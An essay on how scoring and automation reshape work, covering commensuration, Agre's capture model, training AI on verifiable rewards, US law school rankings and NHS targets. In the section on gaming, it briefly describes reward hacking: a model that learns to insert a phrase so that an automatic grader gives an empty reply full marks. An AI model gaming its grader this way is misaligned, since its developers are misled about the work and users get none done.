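# How the push to automate work changes what counts as doing it well

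## How work is turned into something a machine can score

Automating work with AI depends heavily on grading. Developers train an AI model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that score well, and companies that buy AI systems also compare them by score. Work that a program can grade in a second is therefore easier to automate than work that a person has to read and think about, and most jobs contain both kinds. Sociologists, historians and economists have studied for decades what happens to an activity when a number comes to stand for doing it well. The spread of AI raises a new version of their question, which is whether the push to make work gradable changes what people count as success and, if so, which qualities are lost.

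A complaints clerk at a broadband company might get a letter from a woman who was charged twice in June. She has already phoned, and the man who took the call told her, falsely, that the money was on its way. A good clerk refunds the second charge and admits that the man misled her. The clerk also notices that a fault in the billing software caused the double charge, and warns the people who can fix it before a few hundred other customers write in.

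Suppose the company marks each reply out of 100. The clerk earns 40 points for answering within a day, 30 for refunding the right sum and 30 if the customer clicks a smiling face at the end. The scores let managers see that replies have slowed since March, or that one clerk in forty keeps getting the sums wrong, and a customer whose letter would have sat in a tray for three weeks gets an answer. The admission may or may not win a smile, and the warning to the billing team earns nothing. The warning is an unscored value, meaning a quality that people want from the work but that the score does not register. Adding up the points can also give replies with different faults the same total. A prompt, correct but insulting reply gets 70 points, and so does a prompt, charming reply that refunds the wrong amount.

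Sociologists call this step commensuration. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". A metric is a number that stands for how well something is done. Rudeness and bad arithmetic differ in kind, but the company scores them as equally bad. Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a form of power, and here whoever chose the weights of 40, 30 and 30 settled what a clerk should care about. Espeland and Stevens also discuss what is at stake when people call something incommensurable, as a customer does by insisting that no refund makes up for a lie.

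According to *Comparable metrics* (Hauser, 2016), standard measures create a common understanding and let evidence accumulate, but they necessarily lose information. What they lose depends on decisions people make before counting anything. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) points out that measurement rests on classification, which requires agreement about what is being measured. Somebody at the broadband company had to decide whether a polite question about a bill is a complaint, and whether a furious post on social media is one.

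Those decisions then tend to go unnoticed. Berman and Hirschman, in *The Sociology of Quantification*, review eight books and observe that the choices behind a number are explicit while people are fighting over it but disappear from view once it is accepted and widely used. They also borrow the term "data inertia" from one of the books, by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, to describe the tendency of new indicators to follow whatever data already exist. That tendency would explain the 40 points for speed, since the company's mail system already records the time of every message.

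Two rules of thumb describe what often happens once decisions depend on a number. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure they put on it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. Goodhart's law, which comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, is that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities use it to steer the economy. For example, the sociologist Jerome Skolnick found in the 1960s that, where superiors judged detectives by the share of crimes they cleared up, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that some burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed.

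A manager can't use either law to predict how much distortion a given amount of pressure will cause, and plenty of numbers put no pressure on anyone. Berman and Hirschman report the sceptics' point that people promptly ignore many of the figures they produce and use others to justify what they would have done anyway.

### Agre's five stages

Scoring work requires records, and most work does not produce the right ones by itself. *Surveillance and capture*, a 1994 article by the computer scientist Agre, contrasts two ways of thinking about how computers acquire information about people. In the surveillance model, somebody watches people, as secret police do. In the capture model, people systematically reorganise an activity so that a computer can track it in real time. Agre considered the capture model less familiar and traced it to the everyday practice of building computer systems. In *Changing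 Places*, Agre (2001) restated it as a sequence of five stages, using a library's lending desk as the example. The complaints desk goes through the same five stages.

First, a systems analyst studies the existing work and reduces it to basic elements, which are the things a database will represent and the actions that affect them. In the library, the things are readers and books, and the actions are lending a book, taking it back and declaring it missing. At the broadband company, the things might be customers, charges and complaints, and the actions might include opening a complaint, refunding, refusing, replying and closing. If no clerk walked over to the billing team during the analyst's week there, that walk does not become an element.

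Then comes articulation. The analyst writes a grammar that can generate every permitted sequence of actions, and Agre means a grammar in the strict sense of formal language theory. A very small one for complaints would have two rules:

- a complaint consists of *open*, then a *decision*, then *reply*, then *close*;
- a *decision* is either *refund* or *refuse*.

The rules of this grammar generate exactly two histories. They cannot produce a sensible one in which a clerk replies first, waits for the customer's answer, thinks again and then gives a refund.

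In the imposition stage, managers oblige or induce people to act in ways that fit the grammar, through procedures or physical barriers. The library puts a theft detector and a guard at the door, so that no book leaves without a loan record. The broadband company greys out the reply button until the clerk has picked one of twelve categories from a menu. In the next stage, instrumentation, the organization installs the mechanisms that record the work, as the library does when it sticks bar codes on its books. Much office work is now done through a computer, and Agre notes that instrumentation is straightforward there because the steps in the grammar are the commands people already give.

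Elaboration is whatever people then do with the accumulated records. Agre's examples include surveillance, marketing, giving advice, judging performance and controlling quality. The mark out of 100 is added only at this last stage, and it depends on four earlier rounds of decisions. Training an AI model on old complaints also belongs to this stage, and a developer who does it inherits the twelve categories along with everything that clerks forced into them.

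Agre was clear that the method works but has drawbacks. People have to fill in forms and write in a controlled vocabulary. They may balk, use the system superficially, or do the job worse because data entry takes time. More structure lets the system do more, but collecting structured information takes effort, so the designer has to balance the two. One of Agre's cases is software for recording the reasons behind engineering designs. Finely detailed records would be valuable for searching later, but having to break their reasoning into tiny units and type it all in may slow designers down by more than the records are worth.

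A designer can also leave the activity as it is and measure a proxy for what is actually wanted. Agre describes a public display that used a camera to track the heads of passers-by and treated any glance at the screen as interest in the topic on it. Mistakes did little harm, but the display's designers found that people wanted clearer cues about how it worked and how to control it. Agre draws the general lesson that once people realise the system responds to their head movements, the logic of capture begins to take hold. A glance that used to be a sign of interest becomes a way of operating the machine, as does the word "sorry" when clerks learn that the software counts it.

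The people who built such systems disagreed about how much harm the categories themselves do. *Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman, 1993) criticised a type of office software, associated with Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, that sorted what people write at work by intent, such as a request or a promise. Suchman argued that building on such categories brings with it an agenda of discipline and control over an organisation's members. Winograd (1994) answered that no formal theory fully accounts for any human phenomenon, and that the proper test is whether the resulting structure is of real use, in which case "one has a (but not the) valid theory". That test leaves open who has to find the structure useful, so the two positions are compatible. The menu of twelve categories can be useful to a manager who wants to know why complaints rose in June, while it subjects the clerk to the discipline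 and control Suchman feared.

### Why institutions and AI developers want scores

Institutions wanted scores long before anyone wanted to train a machine on them. The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), which Berman and Hirschman describe as the closest thing their scattered field has to a common reference. Porter argued that quantification is a response to distrust, "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Officials whose standing is secure can rely on their own judgment, but those who face hostile outsiders need a rule that the outsiders can check. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, worked out elaborate rules of cost-benefit analysis in the mid-twentieth century largely because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its projects. French state engineers, whose social position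 was more secure, also calculated a great deal but kept more room for discretion.

The argument gives reasons both for and against scoring the complaints desk's work. Head office is three hundred miles away and has never met the clerk, and a regulator may have good reason to doubt the company. A clerk's judgment can be wise, but it can also be a habit of being nicer to customers who live in expensive areas. People who would otherwise have to take the clerk's word for it can check a score. In Porter's account, however, an institution may adopt a number because it can defend it to strangers, which doesn't make the number a good description of the work.

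Cost is another motive for AI developers. A verifiable reward is a training signal computed automatically, for instance by comparing an answer with a known one or by running a set of tests. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a guide from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes how such rewards are used in training. The model produces answers, a program scores each against the known truth (developers can add points for format or for keeping to one language), and an update then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. GRPO, a popular version of the method, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, and the update pushes the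 model towards the right ones in proportion. If all eight are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A quality that earns no reward doesn't directly affect the update either.

All this takes a huge number of grades. If a training run needed a million graded replies to complaints and a person spent five minutes on each, grading them would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly forty years of full-time work for one person. An automatic grader, a program or AI model that scores work without a person judging each result, can grade the same replies in an afternoon.

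In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) forecast how AI would affect jobs. He argued that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether somebody could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For today's AI, he argued, the best predictor is whether a machine can verify the result, because a model can then practise the task. For a model to practise, the developer must be able to start a new attempt, run a great many attempts, and reward each one automatically. By the end of the year, in a review that Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy was describing training on verifiable rewards as the new standard stage in building a language model.

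The complaint meets only some of these requirements. The refund is easy to check because the ledger shows the right sum. The apology is harder, because nobody can send the same angry woman eight different letters to find out which one calms her. A developer can instead use a simulated customer, or a second AI model that predicts how she would feel. The model in training then practises on the simulation.

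Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made much the same case in July 2025 and made it more strongly. Jason Wei, also an AI researcher, starts from the fact that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Others run the opposite way: checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and anybody can invent a diet in a minute that would take years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

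- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check tracks true quality as closely as possible;
- solutions can be ranked, and don't merely pass or fail.

Wei's evidence is mostly the history of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks were easy to verify, and AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei adds that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the list of solved benchmarks is partly a list of what people found convenient to measure, and it cannot show how well AI performs on work left off the list. In Karpathy's account, gradability is a strong advantage, but models may still learn ungradable work through imitation, which Karpathy calls a weaker means, or through skills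 that happen to carry over from other training.

Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and, a little surprisingly, the amount of time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure viewing time to the second, and a system can learn to increase it whether or not the viewers are glad afterwards. "Verifiable" in this sense means that a machine can compute the score reliably. The fourth of the five properties on Wei's list concerns whether the score reflects anything people want, and it is the hardest of the five for a machine to confirm.

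### Three routes of change, and gaming

Wei observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work on it beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests. Making a task gradable can change the work in three separate ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

Selection, which means choosing to automate work that a machine can already check, is the mildest approach. The broadband company automates the refund calculations and leaves the awkward letters to people. Each task stays the same, but the mix of work that gets automated changes and, over time, perhaps also where the money and attention go. This may be entirely good if the clerks now have longer for the awkward letters, but it does harm if the company decides it needs half as many clerks because the calculations are automated.

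Trimming changes the task. To make complaints gradable, the company redefines answering one as choosing a category, computing a refund and writing a courteous reply of under 150 words. A small shortcut can also change a task, as one of Wei's examples shows. Answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player" are tedious to check. A list of famous Dutch players would help, though Wei notes that verification would still take work in many cases. A hurried developer could avoid that work by treating the list as the answer key. Anyone who named a real but obscure player would then be marked wrong, and the task would have become "name a player on this list". This is task redefinition, a change in what people take a task to consist of, so that scoring well comes to count as doing the work.

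Once a score is in place, people and institutions adapt to it. Sociologists use the term "reactivity" for the change in behaviour that comes from being measured, and the response of American law schools to published rankings is a much-studied case. In an older case, from the sociologist Peter Blau's work on government offices, an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, and they held quick interviews that did jobseekers little good. In employment services that judged staff by the number of people placed in work, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. These staff did their jobs and recorded their numbers honestly, but they had come to understand the job as whatever the number measured.

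Selection, trimming and adaptation are honest, unlike gaming, which means raising a score by methods its designers would reject. In AI training, gaming is called reward hacking. Examples of gaming include a clerk who clicks the smiling face on the customer's behalf and a model that learns to insert a phrase that makes the automatic grader give full marks to an empty reply. Designers who object to gaming may look for it and repair the score, but nobody has the same reason to look for the other three, since they can go ahead with everyone's approval.

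The line between gaming a measure and doing the job can move. Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who were behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test, which most observers thought scandalous. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered one. If the schools had accepted this defence, teaching those answers would have counted as doing the job.

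### When scoring helps and when it hurts

None of these routes settles whether people end up worse off, because a score can draw effort away from whatever isn't scored but can also prompt effort that nobody was making before. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the first effect in workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks makes the others relatively less attractive, so workers shift effort away from them. One of their examples was paying teachers by test results, which would probably lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

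An invented example shows how it can go. A clerk spends *s* hours a week on what the company scores, which is prompt replies and correct refunds, and *u* hours on what it doesn't, such as straight explanations and warnings to the billing team. Let the value to customers be

V = √s + √u

Because of the square roots, each further hour on either kind of work adds less than the hour before. With ten hours and no score, the clerk splits them evenly, and value is √5 + √5, or 4.47. When the company introduces the score, the clerk moves to nine hours of scored work and one of unscored work. Value falls about 11%, to √9 + √1, or 4.0, while the part that managers can measure rises 34%, from 2.24 to 3.0. One more hour of unscored work would now add roughly three times as much as one more hour of scored work, but no figure on the manager's screen would show this.

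Suppose the score also makes the clerk work harder, spending 12.25 hours on the scored part and 1.75 on the rest. Value is then 3.5 + 1.32 = 4.82, about 8% more than the 4.47 of the unscored office. Customers are better off, even though they get less candour than they used to. The scored part rises by 57% this time. The manager's number therefore rises substantially both when scoring hurts customers and when it helps them, so the manager can't tell from the number alone which has happened. If the clerk keeps to the nine-to-one split, total hours have to grow by a quarter, from 10 to 12.5, before customers are as well off as they were without scoring. Somebody also has to bear those extra hours, and the formula doesn't account for that.

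The happier result depends on adding the two parts, which assumes that plenty of one good can make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose instead that a quick reply is worth little to a customer who thinks the company is lying to her, and an honest reply is worth little if it comes too late. We can represent this by multiplying the two parts, so that V = √s × √u. With the same hours as before, the even split now gives 5, the nine-to-one split gives 3, and the hard-working clerk, with 12.25 and 1.75 hours, gives 4.63. The clerk's result is now worse than having no score at all, which reverses the earlier conclusion. When people call qualities incommensurable, they are arguing about whether one can compensate for another, and here the answer decides whether the score was a good idea.

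Holmström and Milgrom concluded from their more general model that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no performance incentives, even where good measures of some tasks exist. Another remedy is to put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the others into a separate job without them. A company divides the work this way when it gives the refunds to a machine and the rest of the letter to a clerk. This protects the warning to the billing team only as long as the company still pays someone to notice the problem.

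## Law school rankings in the United States

Each spring U.S. News & World Report, a news publisher, ranks nearly all of the country's law schools. When it published its first list in 1987, a student in Ohio had little reliable information for comparing the local law school with one in Oregon. U.S. News surveyed professors, judges and lawyers about the schools and published the results. The list was immediately popular with applicants (Frye and Ryan, *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, 2025).

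U.S. News also uses data on students, graduates and resources, and combines everything into one score. The table shows the formula used up to the 2020 edition, then the weights just before and after a large revision for the 2024 edition, which came out in the spring of 2023. The last two columns come from TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023).

| Component | Older formula | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
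|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Entrants' test scores and grades, acceptance rate | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| Graduates' jobs, bar exam results and (2023 edition only) debt | 20% | 26% | 58% |
| Staffing, library and (until 2023) spending | 15% | 13% | 7% |

U.S. News combines measures as different as test scores and library resources by converting each figure into a distance from the average school, measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the schools spread out). It then multiplies each distance by a weight and adds up the results. The weights therefore determine how much of a lead in one measure makes up for a deficit in another. In the 2023 edition, the median score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, counted for 11.25% and the ratio of students to teachers for 2%, so a lead of one standard deviation in test scores made up for a deficit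 of more than five and a half in the student-teacher ratio. A year later both counted for 5%, so a lead in one made up for an equal deficit in the other, although there were no new findings about the value of teachers.

Spivey Consulting's *How does U.S. News actually rank law schools* attributes one of Yale's ties for first place to its number of librarians per student, which is almost six standard deviations above average. Yale gained over a full point on the next-best school in this category, even though the category has a weight of only 2%. In employment, which has a weight of 33%, a lead of about a third of a standard deviation would have the same effect.

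Law schools also have different missions. Some send most of their graduates to large firms, and others concentrate on public service or on students who would otherwise have little chance of becoming lawyers. The sociologist Wendy Espeland, interviewed in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), points out that U.S. News could have separated schools with different missions but decided to use one algorithm for all of them. On a single list, admitting applicants with poor scores counts against a school even when giving them a chance is part of its mission.

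### Espeland and Sauder's research

Espeland, who had co-written the 1998 paper on commensuration, heard about the rankings from a colleague who was a former law school dean. The rankings were still new enough that long-serving staff could describe their schools before and after them. Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder, published an article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), and a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). The book draws on observation and, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *New RSF Book Engines of Anxiety in the News*, on more than 200 in-depth interviews with students, deans and other administrators. They also used admissions statistics, schools' brochures and applicants' online message boards.

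The interviews are good evidence of how people explained their decisions, but weaker evidence of how large the effects were, because U.S. News ranked the accredited schools together, leaving no unranked group for comparison. Deans also had a motive to blame the magazine for unpopular choices. Some schools refused to take part. Espeland recalls people who called the project fantastic work but said it could not include their school.

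The 2007 article describes two mechanisms by which the rankings changed what they measured. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a ranking in ways that make it come true. Nobody knows nearly 200 law schools well, and administrators told Espeland and Sauder that respondents to the reputation survey rely on ranks they have already seen. Those answers then accounted for up to 40% of the next score. Applicants can also make a ranking come true. If strong candidates choose the higher-ranked of two nearly identical schools, its entrants have better scores the following year, which creates a real difference between the schools.

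Commensuration, the other mechanism, changes what people pay attention to. In the 2021 interview, Sauder recalls that the deans had a great deal to say about what was special at their schools and were frustrated that outsiders looked only at the number. A common scale also sets each school's position precisely relative to every other's, so a dean can improve a school and still see it fall because its rivals improved faster or did something the dean considers wrong. Sauder suggests teaching people that a change of one rank means nothing, while a change of ten may mean something.

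### Money, job descriptions and gaming

Scholarships are the best-documented case of law schools shifting money toward what the ranking counted. U.S. News scores a school by the median LSAT of its entering class, so all that matters about a student's score is whether it is above or below the median. If a school wants to keep its median at 165, an applicant with 166 helps, while one with 164 does as much harm as one with 150. The test's makers consider a score accurate only to within about three points either way, so the applicants with 164 and 166 may be equally able. The school still has a reason to offer the applicant with 166 a scholarship and reject the one with 164, whatever their work history or family income.

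Admissions officers had always treated the test as one sign of promise among several, but part of their job had in effect become producing a high median score. According to Higher Ed Dive, Espeland and Sauder found that schools now routinely put a high score above everything else in the application, which reduced Black and Latino enrolment and moved aid towards wealthier white and Asian applicants who didn't need it.

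Careers offices changed in a similar way. Their staff had to find out what every graduate was doing on the date U.S. News counted jobs, and they told Espeland and Sauder that this left less time for advising students and meeting employers. The associate deans who gathered such figures knew of colleagues whose schools had fired them because the numbers were too low, and people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these jobs. Candidates for dean learned to bring a plan for the school's rank or reputation to the interview.

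The deans in the study generally knew that a school's rank was not the same as its quality, and the conflict between the two contributed to their anxiety. Sauder wonders whether newer deans, who have never worked without rankings, question them less. If so, these deans would be closer to what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple public measure replaces a person's own values.

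Some schools also gamed the figures. Espeland and Sauder describe pressure on professors to take leave in spring instead of autumn, because the student–faculty ratio counted only those teaching in autumn. Moving leave to spring improved the reported ratio without giving students more teachers over the year.

Jobs that schools paid for are harder to classify. A law school might pay a graduate's salary for a year at a legal aid office. The graduate gets a start, and the office gets a lawyer it could not otherwise afford. The school also gets to count a graduate who might have been unemployed as employed. In 2015 U.S. News announced it would stop giving these jobs full credit. Between the classes of 2014 and 2015, the number of full-time, long-term legal jobs funded by law schools fell from 831 to 398, according to the University of St. Thomas School of Law. The legal news site Above the Law,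 in *Law Schools And The Cynicism Of Disappearing Jobs* (2016), took the fall as a sign that schools had funded the jobs to improve their rankings, though one of its writers had argued earlier that such jobs were not necessarily bad if schools ran them properly.

Some of that drop may be relabelling. The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, changed its reporting rules for these jobs at the same time, and the number of short-term ones rose from 184 to 277. But the total fell by a third, from 1,015 to 675. Schools that funded the jobs only to help their graduates would have had no new reason to cut them that year.

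### What lost ground, and what applicants gained

In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report* (2022), Gerken, the school's dean, wrote that only Harvard and Yale still gave financial aid entirely according to need. LSAC, which runs the LSAT, calls need-based aid at law schools "nearly nonexistent today" and reports that the desire for higher test scores and grades largely drove the shift to merit awards. It also cites the wide availability of federal loans to students who could not pay. Schools would probably compete for strong students without the ranking, but the ranking rewarded them for each point they added to their median scores and gave them almost no credit for helping poor students.

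Espeland and Sauder told Good Authority, a political science site, that law schools devoted to public service or to under-served groups had to choose between their principles and a better rank. The ranking formula included no measure of an applicant's promise beyond test scores and grades, or of a school's willingness to look for it.

There is still a good case for rankings. In *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*, Espeland and Sauder told Farrell that rankings spread because applicants and their parents found the comparisons useful. Before 1987, the people best able to judge a law school were mostly those who already knew lawyers. Espeland also describes a "weird reversal of power" in which applicants, the least powerful people involved, came to matter much more to deans because their choices now affected the rank.

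This pressure has most clearly helped students with employment. A school that had collected three years of expensive tuition could otherwise treat a graduate's failure to find work as the graduate's problem. Counting jobs towards the rank gave deans a reason to care too. Derek Muller, a law professor who studies the rankings, says in Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) that exact positions may be doubtful, but the broad tiers generally match both reputation and how graduates fare.

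Researchers disagree about how closely applicants follow the U.S. News list. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found in *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006) that a change of rank affected a school's applications. Frye and Ryan looked for the effect in data from 2014 to 2023. They made their own list, ranking schools by the test scores and grades of the students who enrolled, on the theory that the most popular schools can enrol the best-qualified students. A rise in the U.S. News list hardly ever led to a rise in their list the next year. For example, the correlation was −0.12 for rank changes between 2014 and 2015 and 0.09 for those between 2020 and 2021, where 1 would be a perfect match.

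The evidence supports the claim that applicants do not chase small yearly changes in rank, but not Frye and Ryan's broader conclusion that applicants have largely stopped caring about rankings and that schools can safely do the same. Frye and Ryan's own earlier work found that the two lists put schools in broadly similar order, so students could still be relying on U.S. News to tell a top-ten school from one ranked eightieth. If so, a dean who reorganises the admissions office to gain two places is seeking a change that few applicants notice.

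### The withdrawal of 2022

On 16 November 2022, Yale Law School, which had ranked first every year, announced that it would stop sending data to U.S. News. Its dean, Heather Gerken, argued that the ranking formula worked against public-interest careers, aid for students in need, and the admission of people from modest backgrounds, all of which she thought the profession ought to value. Yale paid for more public-interest fellowships per student than its peers, but because U.S. News had discounted school-funded jobs since 2015, it counted these graduates almost as if they were unemployed. It did much the same with graduates who went on to a PhD.

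Harvard Law School withdrew the same day and sharply criticized the way U.S. News measured debt. U.S. News had added the measure two years earlier to help students worried about debt. But a school can reduce its graduates' debt either by giving generous aid or by admitting more people who don't need to borrow. Suppose 70 students in a class of 100 take out loans, and the next year's class has ten fewer borrowers and ten more students whose parents pay the fees. The share in debt falls to 60%, and the school looks more affordable even though it has given no additional aid.

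U.S. News replied that law schools had to be accountable to their students, as Hurtado and Maglione reported in *'Profoundly flawed': Yale and Harvard law schools dump U.S. News school rankings* (2022). Schools that refused to cooperate in the early years had fallen sharply in the rankings. Espeland and Sauder warned at the time that leaving would be far riskier for schools outside the elite, but more than 60 schools eventually joined the boycott.

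In January 2023 U.S. News announced a new method, after talks with more than 100 law schools. It cut the weight of reputation surveys and test scores, dropped the debt measures and spending per student, and more than doubled the weight of graduates' employment and bar exam results. It also restored full credit for school-funded fellowships and further study. U.S. News said it needed more time on loan forgiveness, need-based aid and diversity, according to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*. The 2024 edition gave no weight to any of them. Gerken said that watching U.S. News make these decisions had "only cemented" Yale's decision to leave, the Yale Daily News reported in *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*.

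The concession on fellowships and further study affected few people. Figures for 2022 on Muller's blog, Excess of Democracy, show 759 of 35,713 graduates in these categories, or about 2%. At Yale, though, about 12% of a graduating class held school-funded jobs alone, according to figures Muller published the following year. Schools don't have to report whether the jobs they fund serve the public interest, so U.S. News still can't distinguish a fellowship at a legal aid office from a stopgap job. It now gives both full credit, after marking both down for some years.

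### The ranking since 2023

U.S. News also no longer needs schools to cooperate, because it now relies mainly on figures that the ABA requires them to publish. A school that sends nothing still gets a rank. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows Stanford, Yale, Harvard and other boycotting schools on the list year after year. For the 2026 list, 157 of almost 200 schools replied to confirm or correct their data, FindLaw reports.

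Thirty-one schools moved by 20 places or more on the first list under the new formula, compared with four the year before, according to JD Journal. Reputation barely changes from year to year, but a small school's employment rate can shift when a handful of graduates can't find work. U.S. News responded in 2024 by averaging job and bar exam results over two years.

In *Perhaps the most valuable legal education job in the new USNWR rankings* (2023), Muller argued that under the new weights, money spent on professors would count for less and schools had every reason to spend it on careers offices. By the next spring, Muller was calling it "academic malpractice" not to double the size of those offices, in a piece that TaxProf Blog headlined *Law Schools That Don't Double The Size Of Their Career Development Departments* (2024). Students may well be better off if schools take this advice, since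 a larger careers office can help graduates find work as well as track whether they have it.

Muller's 2023 post also shows that the employment figure doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of legal work. U.S. News gives full weight to long-term, full-time jobs that require a law licence or make use of a law degree, and to further study. At each of the ten schools Muller projected would do best on this measure, about 98% or 99% of graduates were in the full-weight categories. At Northwestern, 71% of graduates had gone to firms with more than 100 lawyers, compared with 12% at Texas A&M, where a third worked alone or in small practices. At Yale, 20% had gone into public-interest work. The schools' nearly identical scores don't help an applicant who wants to defend tenants in court choose between them.

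It is harder to tell whether the new weights have improved graduates' prospects. National Jurist's *Most improved law schools for employment* finds that many schools had much better employment results for the classes of 2023 to 2025 than for those of 2012 to 2014, but the overall legal job market was also much stronger by then. Frye and Ryan's data end too early to test whether applicants pay more attention to a ranking that gives heavy weight to employment.

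Law schools have kept giving merit aid even though U.S. News has reduced the ranking weights that encouraged it, cutting that of the median LSAT by more than half by 2024–25. That year, 53 law schools gave grants to at least 94% of their students, according to AccessLex, a non-profit concerned with access to legal education. AccessLex argues that the usual criteria still favour test scores and grades over need. The LSAT still counts towards a school's ranking, and a school that stops offering discounts to high scorers can expect to lose them to rivals that still do.

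The widely publicized boycott changed the weights more than it changed the schools' position. Some of the changes improved the U.S. News formula, which no longer rewards a school for admitting students who don't need loans, or for spending more per student regardless of what the money buys. Critics on the applicants' side think the boycott made the list worse. Above the Law (2025) argued that it cut off data that had given ordinary applicants the knowledge of insiders. Need-based aid, which was central to both Yale's and Harvard's case, used to count for little in the formula and was badly measured, and it is now left out.

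In April 2026 Yale lost first place for the first time. Of its 215 graduates in 2024, 96.2% had long-term, full-time jobs or had gone on to further study, compared with 98.4% of Stanford's 199. Bloomberg Government attributes the change in rank partly to that gap, which Yale would have closed by placing about five more graduates.

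## Targets and payment by results in English medicine

The British government had more power over health care in England than U.S. News had over law schools, because U.S. News could embarrass a dean but not dismiss one. England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) treats patients largely free of charge. In the early 2000s the government tied hospital managers' jobs and family doctors' pay to scores. Hospitals and doctors supplied much of the data for those scores themselves.

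In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argued that organisations were formalising their work so that auditors could check it. Auditors can rarely watch people work, so somebody auditing hygiene in a hospital asks instead for the hand-washing policy, a list of staff who attended the training and a signed log for each ward. A hospital can have all of these documents even if its staff don't wash their hands properly. In Power's account, audits often establish only that a system of records exists, and organisations respond by making themselves auditable.

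The log may also remind a tired nurse to wash their hands. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) later argued that keeping an audit trail makes people inclined to keep producing one, but that auditing can either add value or undermine it. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether patients gain or lose. England is a good place to test this because other parts of the UK did not use its hospital ratings, and the health service later withdrew some of the payments to family doctors.

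### Hospital waiting times

From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for each NHS organisation, based on about 50 measures. These included a small set of key targets, several of them for waiting times. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called this system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning, under which factories met their quotas but neglected quality.

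Reported waits fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. In April to June 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using these departments. The target for ambulance services, set in 1996, was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. After the target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. Since the target was already six years old, the change probably came from the consequences the government had attached to it.

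Waits for planned operations allow a better comparison, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost no patients who had waited more than 12 months for admission. In Scotland, 10% of patients on waiting lists had waited that long, compared with 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and waits in those countries had generally not improved.

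Some of the improvement in England existed only in the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also defined life-threatening emergencies differently, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. The National Audit Office reported that nine hospital organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some emergency departments kept patients queuing outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met it by putting the trolleys in a hallway and counting them as beds.

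Bevan and Hood use "gaming" to mean both tricks like these and the neglect of care that has no target. Neglect can do more harm, and an audit of the targeted figures may not reveal it, because no one has to falsify a record. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

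The star ratings were also a poor guide to the quality of much hospital care. Researchers compared them with the clinical quality of adult intensive care and found no relationship.

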